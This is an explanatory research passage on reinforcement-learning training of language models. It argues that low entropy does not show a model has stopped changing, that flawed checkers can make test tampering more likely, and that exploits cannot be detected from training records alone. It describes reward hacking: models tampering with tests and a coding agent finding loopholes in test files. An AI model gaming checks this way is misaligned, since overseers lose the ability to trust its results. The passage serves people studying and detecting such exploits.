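Low entropy doesn't show whether a model still favours the options it favoured before training. Suppose a model chooses A with 99% probability and B with 1%. Its entropy is 0.056 nats. If training reverses these probabilities, the entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence between the new and original distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is about 4.5 nats.

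Entropy rises temporarily while a single choice reverses, but the average over many choices can hide this. If a strategy depends on 100 such choices and training reverses them one after another, their average entropy never rises by more than about 0.006 nats.

Moya and colleagues derived a result for flawed checkers that suggests a model can move towards a strategy it isn't sampling. When exploits are very rare, the bias term is close to zero, but leakage can still be positive, meaning that reinforcing correct answers makes exploits more likely through shared parameters. For example, rewarding code that passes tests might strengthen a general focus on the tests, which could make tampering with them more likely. Moya and colleagues did not test this for a strategy that never appeared in the rollouts. But if leakage works this way in real training, the absence of a strategy from the rollouts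 is not enough to show that it can't grow.

They also prove that developers can't tell from training records alone whether a model is using exploits, if the checker is the only source of information about correctness. The proof covers the model's probabilities and anything calculated from them, including entropy. The same entropy curve could occur whether every accepted answer is right or many are wrong. Developers need outside information, such as human checks of a sample of accepted answers. In the researchers' experiment with a language model, a correction based on such checks reversed a trend in which reward rose while correctness fell.

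A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves more directly than low entropy does, but it can be far too weak to stop an exploit. Most of the SimHack runs used a coefficient of 0.001. If a one-in-a-million response becomes certain, its log-probability rises by 13.8, so the penalty is about 0.014. Passing the checker was worth 3 points. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but the difference is very large.

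There is also dispute over whether entropy measures adaptability at all. In an online forum discussion of Cui and colleagues' work, an essay compared a collapsed model to a teacher who has learned to answer every question in an authoritative voice. A commenter objected that a teacher who used that voice only when appropriate could have zero entropy and still be flexible. The essayist replied that this teacher would be well adapted to the current classroom but might not adapt if the right responses changed.

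The commenter then pointed out that exploration doesn't have to be random. An ideal learner would choose the action it expected to provide the most useful information, and that choice could be completely predictable. Both agreed that the usual methods for training language models instead depend on random sampling to find better behaviour.

Even so, a model with low entropy can do new things when its context changes. For example, a coding agent might almost always open the test file after a test fails. Its entropy at that point is close to zero, but each new test file could reveal a different loophole, so this habit could lead the agent to exploits it had never used before.

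The best reply to this case is that low entropy usually slows movement, even if it doesn't prevent it. Under the plain policy gradient, an option that the model rarely chooses gains probability very slowly, even if it is better. A model with low entropy on a stable set of tasks is therefore likely to change slowly from then on. Developers have to compare its behaviour with the original model's to find out how far it has already moved.
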